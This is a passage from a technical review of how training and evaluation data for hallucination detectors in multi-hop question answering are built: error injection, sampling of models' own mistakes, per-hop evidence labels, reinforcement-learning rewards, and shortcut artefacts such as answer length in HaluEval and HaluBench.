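| Procedural: off-topic | Step 2: "According to the passage on the 7th Earl, he inherited the earldom in 1721." | The passage supports this, but the date does not help to identify a grandfather. |
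| Attribution: contradictory | Step 2: "According to the passage on the 6th Earl, his father was Sir John Brownlow, 3rd Baronet." | The passage names the 5th Earl as his father. Brownlow was his wife's father. |
| Logical: fallacy | Step 3: "All three men are called John Cecil, so the 5th Earl is the 7th Earl's paternal grandfather." | The conclusion is true, but sharing a name does not make one man another's grandfather. |
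| Final answer: wrong conclusion | Step 4: "Answer: John Cecil, 6th Earl of Exeter." | Step 3 concluded that the grandfather was the 5th Earl. The 6th was the father. |

The Brownlow error resembles the Berlin Philharmonic one, since the name comes from a gold passage and belongs to the right kind of person. Brownlow is even the 7th Earl's grandfather, though on his mother's side. A researcher can use 2WikiMultihopQA's triples to write such an error deliberately and record that it lies in the second hop.

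The fallacy leaves the final answer correct, so anyone who labelled this chain by its answer would mark it as sound, and a detector trained on that label would learn to accept bad reasoning. The answer could also survive the off-topic step if the model found the 6th Earl's father in the next one. Step-level injection can therefore produce negative examples that a comparison with the gold answer would miss.

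However, some of SAFE's error types mark departures from a prescribed procedure rather than mistakes in reasoning. If a model swapped steps 1 and 2, it would name the 6th Earl's father before establishing that the 6th Earl was relevant. Kwon and colleagues would call this premature attribution, though the two facts support the conclusion in either order. Their rule against continuing after reaching the answer is also hard to apply. Read literally, it could rule out step 3 of the valid chain, because steps 1 and 2 already contain everything needed to name the 5th Earl. Yet their planning instructions require every chain to end with a logical step like step 3. A researcher who injects an error knows which type they chose, but another annotator might reasonably classify the same step differently.

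Even so, some evidence suggests that labels for error types are useful. For each of six error types, Li and colleagues trained a process reward model, which is a detector that scores each step of a solution. They used the scores to choose among 64 solutions to each problem. With Longformer as the base model, the chosen solution was correct for 94% of GSM8K problems and 57% of MATH problems. A single detector trained on the same injected errors, but with each step labelled only as right or wrong, reached 89% and 54%. A detector trained on the smaller set of human-labelled steps reached 89% and 53%.

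The comparison does not isolate the value of the type labels, because six models together have more capacity than one. Li and colleagues also tried a single detector that distinguished all the types, but it was worse at identifying errors than the six separate ones. Their results do show that training on injected errors can work as well as training on a small set of human labels, even when the detector learns only to tell right from wrong.

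### Answer accuracy with SAFE's verifier

Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B as the verifier. It receives the question, the passages and the chain so far, and returns an error type, a diagnosis of the latest step and an instruction for what to do next. A second model, the generator, writes the chain one step at a time. If the verifier finds an error, the generator can retry the step up to three times before moving on. The chain has at most ten steps.

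They tested five generators with 4 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each dataset. In the self-verification condition, each generator checked its own steps instead of relying on the trained verifier. The table gives the percentage of answers that gpt-oss-120b, which also wrote the training data, graded as correct, averaged over the five generators.

| Condition | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Average |
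|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verification | 80.8 | 85.5 | 63.9 | 76.7 |
| Self-verification | 78.6 | 83.7 | 63.3 | 75.2 |
| Verifier trained on injected errors only | 88.2 | 88.3 | 71.7 | 82.7 |
| Verifier trained with the hard cases added | 90.7 | 90.1 | 75.9 | 85.6 |

Self-verification made the answers slightly worse, while the full verifier raised average accuracy by 8.9 points. Qwen3-8B answered 80.6% of questions correctly without verification, 77.5% when it checked itself and 86.3% with the trained verifier. That verifier is a version of the same model, so its size cannot explain the difference, and the training must have helped.

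In one of Kwon and colleagues' examples, the question was whether Missisa Lake and Lake Eden are in the same country. A generator stated that Lake Eden was in New York, citing a passage about a place there called Eden. The generator found no error when it checked its own step, but the trained verifier flagged a contradiction because another passage places Lake Eden in Alberta.

Another question was which of two films had the director who died earlier. The generator began by stating when Chester Withey died, before establishing that he had directed either film. In the self-verification condition, it accepted this step and eventually answered with Withey's name instead of the film's title. The trained verifier labeled the step a premature attribution and instructed the generator to identify the director first, after which the generator reached the right film. Kwon and colleagues blame the original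 failure on the missing link between Withey and the film. If they are right, the rule about order has a practical benefit, even though a true fact stated too early is still true.

Answer accuracy is an indirect measure of error detection, though, because the verifier also tells the generator what to do next, even when a step is correct. The five generators' average scores ranged from 66.6% to 80.7% without verification and from 84.3% to 86.3% with the full verifier. Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest, gained almost 19 points. The narrower range suggests that the verifier was doing much of the planning. A verifier that was mediocre at spotting errors but good at planning could produce some of the same improvement. Measuring detection alone would require comparing the verifier's verdicts with independent labels for the generators' steps.

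### Errors that injection missed

Kwon and colleagues suspected that injected errors would not fully represent the mistakes models make. After training a first version of the verifier on synthetic examples, they looked for recurring weaknesses, such as confusing things with similar names and struggling with complicated numerical comparisons. They had gpt-oss-120b write corrected labels for such cases and added the resulting 848 examples to the training data.

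These examples make up about 7% of the final training set, but they raised average accuracy by 2.9 points, from 82.7% to 85.6%. This is about a third of the verifier's total improvement over no verification. The gain from these examples was largest on MuSiQue, at 4.2 points, compared with 2.5 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 1.8 on HotpotQA. It also varied a lot between generators, with 6.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B and only 0.4 for Qwen2.5-14B.

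The most natural explanation is that the injected errors left out some of the mistakes that matter in practice. The quantity of new data is a less likely explanation, because 848 examples are a small addition to more than 10,000, and a general benefit should have been more evenly spread. It is harder to tell whether the new examples helped because they were realistic or because they were difficult, since Kwon and colleagues chose them for both. Training a verifier with 848 extra injected errors, selected to be equally hard, would help separate the two.

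Gao and colleagues report a mistake that shows one way real errors can differ from injected ones. When identifying the 2nd Earl of Arran's grandfather, Qwen3-8B found the right man but continued up the family tree and named a different Sir Arthur Gore. Under SAFE's rules, the unnecessary continuation is a procedural error and the conclusion is a fallacy, so the chain contains two errors of different types. The similar names may have contributed to both.

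Single-step injection does not produce chains like this, because every step before the corrupted one is valid. This matters less if the verifier catches the first error and the generator corrects it. But if the verifier misses that error, it has to judge a conclusion from a chain that already contains a mistake.

Procedural errors account for 64.1% of the faults that SAFE's verifier found in the generators' chains. The order of the checks inflates this share, because a false step that is also repetitive or irrelevant counts only as procedural. The figure therefore may not show that models take repetitive or irrelevant steps more often than false ones. It also depends on the verifier's judgement, so the breakdown leaves out any errors the verifier tends to miss.

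Li and colleagues test more directly whether injected errors can prepare a detector for real ones. They collected ChatGPT's solutions to MATH problems, and five specialists in language processing labelled the errors by hand, with 50 solutions for each error type. For steps that conflicted with the information in the problem, the detector trained on injected errors had an F1 of 0.53 on these solutions, compared with 0.49 on new injected errors. The scores are not strictly comparable, because the share of faulty steps may differ between the two sets. Both scores are low, but the detector does not seem to do much worse on ChatGPT's own mistakes than on injected ones, at least for this type of error.

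## The case for labelling models' own mistakes

A detector in use has to catch the mistakes that models make by themselves, so some researchers train it on errors sampled from models instead of deliberately written ones. SAFE's results give this approach some support, since the verifier improved noticeably once its training data included cases that the injected errors had missed. Some also argue that each model needs its own training set because mistakes differ from one model to another.

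Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, give an example of a model error that would be hard to write by hand. A HotpotQA question asks for the headquarters city of the multinational company founded by Robert Smith. They sampled four responses from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Three answered New York, one through the brokerage Smith Barney, another through the advertising agency Ogilvy and the third through a company it called "Smith & Nance". The bridge entity changed from run to run while the wrong answer stayed the same. Replacing one step of a valid chain would not reproduce this pattern, because it produces only one wrong bridge entity.

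Injection also cannot supply labels for probes that predict whether a model's answer will be wrong, using its activations on the question and passages before it writes anything. Whether the answer will be wrong depends on the model as well as the question, so the only way to get the label is to run the model.

### From sampled answers to a training set

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on questions from the dataset, with or without the passages, and collect one or more answers to each.
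2. Compare each answer with the gold answer, using exact match, word overlap or an LLM judge.
3. Store the label with the text of the output, or with the model's activations if the detector is a probe.
4. Train the detector on some of the questions and test it on the others.

Suppose a model answers the question about the 7th Earl of Exeter's grandfather ten times and correctly names the 5th Earl seven times. A researcher can store seven correct examples and three hallucinated ones, or a single example labelled 0.3, the share of wrong answers.

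Like any labels based on the final answer, these do not identify the step that went wrong, and they mark faulty reasoning as sound when it happens to reach the right answer.

### ReTruthQA

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, added several checks to this procedure when they built ReTruthQA, a dataset of mathematics, science and multi-hop questions. They studied hallucinations in which the reasoning is coherent and persuasive but leads to a false conclusion.

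For the multi-hop part, they drew 1,000 questions at random from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle, a small set of hand-written two-hop questions. They sampled 20 responses per question from two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters. The prompt contained only the question, so the models had to answer from memory.

Sun and colleagues then looked for the point at which each wrong response became unrecoverable. They cut the reasoning off after a given step and had the model finish it 16 times. They labelled the response as hallucinated only if, from some step onward, more than 90% of these continuations (at least 15 of the 16) failed. This rule excludes accidental slips, where the model would usually have reached the right answer from the same point. To avoid testing every step, they used a form of binary search, which repeatedly halves the stretch of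 reasoning where the error could be.

Next, GPT-4o-mini screened out wrong responses whose reasoning was plainly illogical. Two annotators with computer science backgrounds then checked borderline cases, spending at most three minutes on each multi-hop response. If they found no error in that time but the answer was wrong, the response entered the dataset as a hallucination.

The time limit makes it hard to tell whether these errors are persuasive. Sun and colleagues put a typical response at 2,000 to 3,000 words and normal reading speed at 200 to 300 words a minute, so an annotator could read at most 900 words in the three minutes allowed. Unless the multi-hop responses were much shorter than the others, the annotators may have missed some errors because they did not get to them.

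The multi-hop part of the finished dataset has 184 questions and 1,186 responses, less than 6% of those sampled. Each question has an average of 3.7 hallucinated responses and 2.7 sound ones.

The detector that Sun and colleagues tested, called RHD, uses the activations of the model that wrote the response. It converts the activations of several late layers into predictions of the next token, and measures how much these differ from the final layer's prediction. The reasoning score of a step is the average difference over its tokens and the chosen layers:

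R(step) = average of JSD(final layer's prediction, earlier layer's prediction)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical. Sun and colleagues interpret a low score as shallow pattern-matching, because the late layers barely change the prediction, and a very high one as overthinking. RHD combines four features in a weighted sum:

- the average reasoning score;
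- how much the score fluctuates in the first half of the response;
- how strongly the last quarter of the steps attends to earlier steps with unusually low or high scores;
- whether high scores coincide with text that the model itself rates as improbable.

For the main test, Sun and colleagues kept one hallucinated and one sound response to each question. RHD had an AUROC of 0.736 on the 7B model's responses and 0.726 on the 14B model's. GPT-4o, used as a judge, had an AUROC of 0.712 on the 7B model's responses. Response length alone gave 0.582 for the 7B model and 0.597 for the 14B model.

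RHD's lead over GPT-4o is small for a test on so few questions. The comparison is also biased against GPT-4o, because GPT-4o-mini had already removed the errors it could recognise, and the two models probably recognise many of the same ones.

The best weights for the four features differed considerably between the two models. For the 7B model, the search set every weight to zero except the one for attention to suspicious earlier steps. For the 14B model, it gave the largest weight to the average reasoning score. This is consistent with even closely related models going wrong in different ways, but with so little data the search could also have fitted chance differences.

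### A separate dataset for each model

In *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026) built a separate dataset for each of five models because they think hallucination depends on the model. All five models have fewer than 10 billion parameters. For HotpotQA, they took 3,000 questions from each of its three difficulty levels and supplied the passages.

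The soft label for each question was the share of wrong answers among ten sampled from the model. An answer counted as correct if it contained the gold answer or was close enough to it in both wording and meaning. Labelling all 9,000 questions this way takes 90,000 answers per model.

Ten samples give a more precise estimate than one of how often the model gets a question wrong. If it does so with probability p, the share of wrong answers among N samples has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/N. For p = 0.3, the label's standard deviation is 0.46 with one sample and 0.14 with ten. The usual alternative is to label only the model's default answer, produced by choosing the most probable token at each step. If that answer is right, the label is 0, even if the model would be wrong in four samples out of ten.

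The probe averages the activations across the prompt's tokens, using weights learned in training, and converts the result into a probability of error. Miftakhova and Zaytsev also trained probes on the activations for the finished answer. The table gives AUROC on HotpotQA. The first column shows a baseline that uses only the number of words in the question and passages.

| Model | Prompt length | Before the answer, default-answer labels | Before the answer, soft labels | After the answer, soft labels |
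|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.509 | 0.544 | 0.625 | 0.681 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.595 | 0.581 | 0.588 | 0.727 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.503 | 0.748 | 0.748 | 0.748 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.513 | 0.601 | 0.655 | 0.728 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.526 | 0.633 | 0.633 | 0.693 |

Soft labels helped the early probe on three of the five models. On the other two, the scores for both kinds of label match to four digits, which would be surprising for probes trained on different labels and may be a copying error. For Qwen2.5-7B, counting the words in the prompt worked slightly better than the early probe. Waiting for the answer helped on every model except Qwen3.5-9B.

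The early probe's AUROC ranges from 0.588 to 0.748 across models, so the same method can be nearly useless on one and moderately good on another. This does not establish that the models make different mistakes, because Miftakhova and Zaytsev did not train a detector on one model's errors and test it on another's. A probe needs new data for each model anyway, but a text classifier could in principle serve them all. Their experiment does not show whether the classifier would need a separate training set for each model.

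### Labels for individual hops

*Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Mo, Mo and Zhu) uses MuSiQue's record of each hop to label the evidence available to a system at that hop. If the passages lack the fact needed for a hop, any answer to that hop is unsupported.

Mo and colleagues' system used GPT-4.1-mini to break MuSiQue questions into sub-questions and retrieved three passages for each by keyword search, keeping the passages from earlier hops. For every hop that MuSiQue records, they gave an LLM judge, also GPT-4.1-mini, the sub-question and the passages retrieved so far, and had it check whether the passages contained the needed fact. They withheld the recorded answer so that the judge could not simply search for it.

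On a balanced sample of 200 hops, the judge agreed with human labels 92% of the time. Guessing would give 50% agreement, so Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance, is (0.92 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.84. In 12 of the 16 disagreements, the judge missed a fact that the human had found, so its labels slightly overstate how often facts are missing.

The judge then labelled 46,610 hops from MuSiQue's training questions, and Mo and colleagues trained DeBERTa-v3-large, a text classifier with 435 million parameters, to reproduce those labels. They spent about $100 on language model calls and $80 on training, far less than human labels for that many hops would cost.

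They also tried a cheaper way to label hops, which was to check whether the recorded intermediate answer appeared anywhere in the passages. This overstates how often the fact is present, at 59.8% of hops instead of 49.1%. They compared three versions of the classifier:

| Training labels | Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer appears in the passages | Sub-question only | 54.7% |
| LLM judge | Sub-question only | 63.6% |
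| LLM judge | Sub-question and passages | 79.4% |

The better labels added 8.9 points and the passages another 15.8. A classifier given only the sub-question cannot check the evidence, so the first gain must come from learning which sub-questions tend to lack it. Later hops lack it much more often, with the fact present for 68.5% of first hops but only 18.5% of fourth hops. A rule based on the hop's position alone reaches 64.9%, slightly better than the second classifier. The comparison lacks a classifier trained on the cheaper labels with the passages included, which would show how much the judge's labels matter when a detector has the evidence.

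The classifier's flags predict wrong answers. The system answered 68.7% of questions correctly when the classifier flagged no hops and 8.5% when it flagged four. Searching again at the flagged hops raised accuracy from 51.9% to 55.6%. Searching again at every hop took twice as many searches and raised it to 54.6%. On HotpotQA, the same classifier raised accuracy from 48.1% to 53.2%. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it flagged no hops until Mo and colleagues retrained it, and even then the extra searches made almost no difference.

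#### Two counts of extraction failures

Mo and colleagues distinguish two reasons a fact may be missing. In a retrieval failure, the system did not find the gold passage. In an extraction failure, it found the passage, but the judge still marked the needed fact as missing. They report extraction failures in 27.3% of hops, but a second count in the same paper gives about 9%.

The larger figure counts a gold passage if it is among the passages the system accumulated over the run, while the smaller one counts it only if the system retrieved it at the hop in question.

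| Outcome | Accumulated passages | Retrieved at that hop |
|---|---|---|
| Gold passage not retrieved | 1,962 (30.7%) | 3,129 (48.9%) |
| Gold passage retrieved, fact missing | 1,749 (27.3%) | 598 (9.3%) |
| Gold passage retrieved, fact present | 2,690 (42.0%) | 2,677 (41.8%) |

Under the looser rule, the gold passage counts as retrieved for 1,164 more hops. Nearly all of these become extraction failures, while the number of hops with the fact present rises by only 13. This is odd because when the system retrieved the gold passage at the hop itself, the judge found the fact 82% of the time. Most likely, the looser count includes gold passages that the system retrieved after the point in the run where the judge assessed the hop. If so, most of the extra extraction failures are late retrievals, and 9% is the better estimate.

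The choice of rule affects the paper's main conclusion. Extraction failures make up 47% of all failures under the looser rule and 16% under the stricter one. The looser figure suggests that better search would solve only about half the problem. A developer who used the looser rule to label training data by error type would also teach a detector that many late retrievals were failures to find a fact in a passage.

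### Gold answers as rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, receives a reward for each and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. Multi-hop datasets are convenient for this because a program can compare each answer with the gold one. Reinforcement learning also keeps the labels up to date, because the errors always come from the current model. Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *FaithRL* that a fixed collection of a model's early failures no longer matches its abilities once training has changed it.

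Training that rewards a model with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else can encourage hallucination, because a guess may earn the reward and "I don't know" cannot. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) found that models trained this way at large scale, or distilled from models that were, hallucinated more on three benchmarks than models without such training.

FaithRL, the system that Gui and colleagues propose, uses both the gold answers and the gold evidence. Some of its training questions come with passages that lack necessary evidence, and the correct response to these is "I don't know". A hallucination is any answer that is neither correct nor "I don't know".

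Before training, Gui and colleagues measure the model's rate of correct responses, x₀, and its rate of hallucination, y₀. These set the rewards:

- a correct response earns +y₀;
- "I don't know" earns 0 if the question was answerable;
- a hallucination earns −x₀.

If a model starts with 60% correct responses (x₀) and 30% hallucinations (y₀), a correct response scores 0.3 and a hallucination scores −0.6. On an answerable question, a model with probability p of being right can expect 0.3p − 0.6(1 − p) from answering, which is positive only if p is above 2/3. In general, the threshold is x₀/(x₀ + y₀), so a model that starts out more accurate needs to be surer of an answer before giving it. If the two rates were reversed, the threshold would be 1/3.

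FaithRL samples a group of responses to each question and converts each reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If the model above gives two correct responses, one unnecessary refusal and one hallucination, the rewards are 0.3, 0.3, 0 and −0.6. Their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 0.37, so the advantages are about 0.82, 0.82, 0 and −1.63. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

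A verifier then checks whether each step relies only on the gold evidence, and FaithRL uses the result to adjust that step's advantage. If the response's advantage is positive, supported steps receive all of it and unsupported steps receive only a fraction α. If it is negative, unsupported steps receive the full penalty and supported steps receive only the fraction α. For example, the hallucinated response might correctly name the 6th Earl as the 7th Earl's father, then wrongly give the 4th Earl as the grandfather. If α is 0.2, the correct step receives a penalty of 0.33 and the wrong step receives the full 1.63.

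Compared with earlier reinforcement learning methods, FaithRL reduced hallucination by an average of 4.7 percentage points on 2WikiMultihopQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, and raised the rate of correct responses by 1.6 points. But Gui and colleagues assume each question has only one set of necessary evidence, so the verifier would treat the steps of another valid line of reasoning as unsupported.

Other systems combine the gold answer with different checks. Li and Ng add the average score of the sentences in the reasoning, where a sentence scores 1 if the evidence entails it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. In *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026) calculate the reward as the answer's F1 against the gold answer minus a risk score produced by a hallucination detector, a probe trained on true and false answers to general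 questions. With Qwen3-8B, 21.2% of their system's answers on a separate benchmark, RAGTruth, contained unsupported claims, compared with 32.0% for the best competing system.

Training does not always require gold answers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MARCH*, trained a model on questions and passages from 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue without using the answers. The model splits its response into claims, turns each into a question and answers these questions from the passages without seeing the response. It receives a penalty if any claim differs from the new answer to its question, so there is no penalty for a mistake that the model makes both times.

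### Where to find enough errors

Strong models make few mistakes on these datasets when given the passages, and wrong labels become a larger problem as real mistakes become rarer. If a model's answer differs from the gold answer on six questions in 100, and the gold answer is wrong on two of those six, a third of the answers labelled as hallucinations are correct. Researchers who want more errors can use weaker models, choose harder questions or withhold the passages, but each option changes what the detector learns.

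The models in ReTruthQA and in Miftakhova and Zaytsev's study have at most 14 billion parameters. If mistakes depend on the model, as the case for sampling assumes, using a model's own errors is hardest with the strong models that people most want to monitor.

Harder questions produce more errors from the same model, but a detector can then use a question's difficulty, like its type, as a clue to the label. Sun and colleagues avoid this in their main test by pairing a hallucinated response with a sound one to the same question. This limits the test to questions that the model sometimes gets right, so it excludes mistakes that the model makes every time.

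Withholding the passages changes the kind of error a model makes. A model answering the Cecil question from memory may not have learned who the 6th Earl's father was and may make up a name. With the passages, it is more likely to confuse two people they mention, such as the 5th Earl and Sir John Brownlow. A probe trained on the first kind of error may learn to recognise missing knowledge, which would help little when the model has the right fact in its prompt and misreads it.

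## The case that detectors learn the dataset instead of the error

A trained detector uses whatever features predict its labels, even if they have nothing to do with reasoning. Sceptics argue that many detectors score well because of such shortcuts. Both ways of obtaining errors can create these shortcuts. When a language model writes false answers on request, they may differ in style from the gold answers. When researchers collect a model's own mistakes, the mistakes cluster on certain kinds of question, so a detector can predict many of them without reading the answer.

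### Answer length in HaluEval

The clearest example of a shortcut comes from a popular test set for detectors. *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) built it by having ChatGPT write false answers to 10,000 HotpotQA questions.

Li and colleagues gave ChatGPT the question, relevant facts from Wikipedia and the gold answer, and told it to write a plausible but false answer in one of four ways: contradicting the facts, misunderstanding the question, answering at the wrong level of detail or drawing a bad inference. They obtained two candidates per question, one by giving all the instructions at once and the other by giving them in stages. ChatGPT then picked the more plausible candidate.

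Some of the false answers look much like gold ones. For a question about a politician's party, the gold answer is "Conservative" and the false one is "Labour Party". But the instructions allowed a false answer to be about five words longer than the gold one, so ChatGPT could turn a two-word name into a sentence, and it sometimes exceeded that limit. *Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a detector of that name, reprints an example in which the question asks which city two skyscrapers are in. The correct answer, New York City, has three words, while the false answer is a 13-word sentence that places the skyscrapers in Albany. Over half of the false answers (5,102) came from the instruction to answer at the wrong level of detail, which may have made them longer.

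Volodichev and colleagues found that the correct answers in HaluEval are mostly short names, while the false ones are mostly long sentences. Counting the words in an answer is enough to tell them apart with an AUROC of 0.970, where 1 is a perfect score.

A detector that learned to accept short answers and flag long ones would be of little use. For a question about the 7th Earl of Exeter's grandfather, it would accept the wrong answer "4th Earl" and flag the correct answer "The 7th Earl's paternal grandfather was John Cecil, 5th Earl of Exeter". Chatbots usually answer in sentences, so it would flag most of their answers.

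The length shortcut mainly affects detectors that learn from HaluEval's labels. When Li and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether individual answers were hallucinated, it was right only 62.6% of the time. They suggest that the false answers were hard to spot because they closely resembled the gold ones, although the two differed in length. ChatGPT saw only a few worked examples in its prompt, probably too few to learn that long answers were usually false, but a detector trained on thousands of labelled answers could easily learn this.

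Error injection does not have to leave such an obvious trace. In SAFE, the same model wrote the valid and the corrupted steps in the same format, so a detector could not tell them apart by author or layout. Osiris is closer to HaluEval because its correct answers came from MuSiQue and its false ones from GPT-4o, although Shan and colleagues told GPT-4o to change the gold answer only subtly.

### PARALLAX's explanation for high scores

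In PARALLAX, Hussain and Kantarcioglu extend the sceptical case to much of the field. They ran 22 detection methods on Llama-3.3-70B across six test sets, and a few of the methods on eleven other models. They state that four of the six sets, including HaluEval, put a correct and a hallucinated answer in the same prompt, so a detector can exploit differences in wording. To measure this, they used a control based on tf-idf word weights:

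control score = cos(tf-idf of the hallucinated answer, tf-idf of the reference answer)

The cosine is 1 if the two texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. The control's AUROC on HaluEval is 0.98. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that a detector with a similar score there may have detected only differences in surface text.

The HaluEval paper does not support Hussain and Kantarcioglu's account of the prompts. In its main test, Li and colleagues showed the judge only one answer, either the gold or the false one, chosen at random. They added the correct answer in one side experiment, and ChatGPT's accuracy fell to 49.2%, about the same as guessing. Hussain and Kantarcioglu may have built their own prompts with both answers, but this would not explain the high scores that other researchers obtained with one answer per prompt.

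Their control also has an unfair advantage because it uses the reference answer, which a detector in use doesn't have. If the reference is "Conservative", a sound answer of "Conservative" has a similarity of 1 and a false answer of "Labour Party" has a similarity of 0, so the control separates them perfectly. A score of 0.98 is therefore weak evidence that a detector could find a shortcut. Counting words is better evidence for the same complaint, since it requires only the answer being checked.

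Hussain and Kantarcioglu also tested DRIFT, a probe they designed to track how activations change between layers. Its AUROC on HaluEval was 0.96 with the supplied answers but 0.62 when the model wrote its own. They attribute the difference to the artefact, but the second test also replaced ChatGPT's deliberate errors with the model's own mistakes, which may be harder to detect. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because the paper's other tables give 0.91 and 0.64 for DRIFT on HaluEval.

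### What HaluBench contains

Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that some detectors do well on HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields. SAPLMA and DRIFT, two probes that need labels, both reached an AUROC of about 0.91 with Llama-3.3-70B and averaged about 0.88 over the twelve models. Most methods that needed no labels did much worse, and SelfCheckGPT scored 0.54. They consider HaluBench a fair test because, by their account, models wrote its answers freely and a judge labelled them afterwards.

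Ravi and colleagues, who created HaluBench, describe something quite different. Its 14,900 answers come from three kinds of source:

- HaluEval supplied 10,000 answers, or 67% of the set.
- Four other question-answering datasets supplied 1,000 each. Half of these are gold answers, and the other half are gold answers that GPT-4o altered to make them subtly wrong.
- RAGTruth, a collection of model outputs that people checked for unsupported claims, supplied 900.

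Only the RAGTruth answers, 6% of the total, fit the description in PARALLAX. A random sample of 500 answers, the number Hussain and Kantarcioglu used, would include about 336 from HaluEval.

HaluBench therefore inherits HaluEval's shortcut. Volodichev and colleagues trained a classifier on only the words and two-word phrases in the answers, without the questions or passages, and it reached an AUROC of 0.842 on a test split of HaluBench. Word count alone gave 0.727. PARALLAX's own results contradict the claim that surface text is uninformative on HaluBench. A diagram in the paper shows the tf-idf control at about 0.50 on HaluBench and RAGTruth, but the main results list 0.77 for HaluBench and no value for RAGTruth.

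The probes' 0.91 is higher than 0.842, but much closer to it than to chance. SAPLMA's results also suggest that it used the shortcut. It scored only 0.54 on HaluEval, even though two thirds of HaluBench comes from there. The most likely explanation is that Hussain and Kantarcioglu presented the two sets differently. On HaluBench the probe saw one answer at a time, so the answer's length could indicate the label. Length would no longer do so if every HaluEval prompt contained both answers.

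### Detection after length matching

If shortcuts fully explained detectors' performance, removing the shortcuts would make detectors fail. Volodichev and colleagues tested this by matching HaluEval's answers for length, keeping equal numbers of sound and hallucinated answers at each word count. For example, if 300 sound answers and 12 hallucinated ones had two words, they would keep 12 of each.

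Only 1,108 of HaluEval's 10,000 answers remained. Length had an AUROC of exactly 0.500 on these answers and 0.586 on the whole filtered set of 6,008, where shorter answers were slightly more likely to be hallucinated.

They then trained and tested their Qwen3 probes on the filtered set. Some of the probes also used attention, a measure of how strongly the model draws on each earlier token. The table gives AUROC for some of these probes, the text-only baselines and the best of nine LLM judges. The last column covers the question-answering part of RAGTruth, which Volodichev and colleagues tested separately.

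| Detector | HaluBench, length-matched | RAGTruth questions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words in the answer | 0.580 | 0.702 |
| Words and phrases in the answer | 0.663 | 0.726 |
| Probe on activations, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.792 | 0.864 |
| Probe on activations, Qwen3-8B | 0.846 | 0.862 |
| Probe on activations and attention, Qwen3-8B | 0.881 | 0.874 |
| Best LLM judge, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.859 | 0.909 |

Matching reduced the AUROC of the word-based classifier from 0.842 to 0.663, but the activation probes scored at least 0.79. This is good evidence that the probes detect more than answer style. The LLM judge's result supports the same conclusion, because its prompt contained at most eight labelled examples, which gave it little chance to learn the dataset's peculiarities.

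Not every probe passed this test. One that used seven simple attention features scored between 0.627 and 0.660 on the filtered set, no better than a text-only baseline that used the words of the answer. Without that baseline, the probe's score would have looked like modest success at detecting hallucinations.

The baselines use only the answer, so they cannot rule out shortcuts that involve the passages. For instance, a probe might check whether the answer's words appear in the passages. This would catch an invented name, but not a wrong answer such as Sir John Brownlow, who appears in the passages as the 7th Earl's other grandfather.

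### Length as a real sign of error

RAGTruth contains answers that models generated normally and people labelled. Even so, word count predicts which answers to its questions are hallucinated with an AUROC of 0.702, because hallucinated answers tend to be longer. Using errors that models make in normal operation therefore does not remove the link between length and label.

This link probably has a different cause from the one in HaluEval. A longer answer makes more claims, and one unsupported claim is enough for a hallucination label. If each claim independently had a 5% chance of being unsupported, about 10% of two-claim answers and about 40% of ten-claim answers would contain a hallucination. Length would still help flag hallucinations in new answers from similar models, but it could not show which claim was wrong.

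Hussain and Kantarcioglu call RAGTruth an unsolved benchmark for activation-based methods and state that all their methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57, but their results table includes two values outside that range, 0.39 and 0.78. SAPLMA scored 0.46 and DRIFT 0.47, far below the roughly 0.86 that Volodichev and colleagues obtained with probes on activations.

The amount of training data may explain much of this difference. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained on 400 of their 500 RAGTruth examples, which mixed news and question answering. Volodichev and colleagues trained on 3,921 answers, all from question answering. A probe that does worse than counting words probably had too little suitable data to learn from, so its failure is weak evidence that activations contain no useful signal.

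### Shortcuts in the question

A detector trained on a model's own mistakes can find shortcuts before it reads any answer. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, studied probes that predict whether a model will answer correctly from memory. They describe three shortcuts that depend only on the question:

- **Subject area:** a model may know more about science than history, so the probe can learn to flag history questions. It does not have to detect whether the model knows the particular fact.
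- **Form of the question:** a guess is right about half the time on a question with two possible answers, and almost never on an open one.
- **Incomplete answer lists:** a dataset may list only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, though he was also a mathematician. A model that answers "mathematics" then counts as hallucinating. If such gaps are common in one subject, the probe learns to flag that subject.

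To estimate the combined effect, Seo and colleagues trained a second classifier to predict the same model's errors from the question alone. Its input was a numerical summary of the question produced by sBERT, a language model with only 22.7 million parameters. They assumed that sBERT could represent a question's topic and form but had learned too few facts to answer it, and that it had no information about which facts the larger model had learned.

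They then subtracted the second classifier's score from the probe's:

A(model) ≈ A(question and model) − A(question)

Here A is a performance measure such as AUROC. A(question and model) is the score of the probe, whose input reflects both the question and the model's knowledge. A(question) is the score of the classifier given only the question. The difference estimates how much of the probe's score comes from information about the model.

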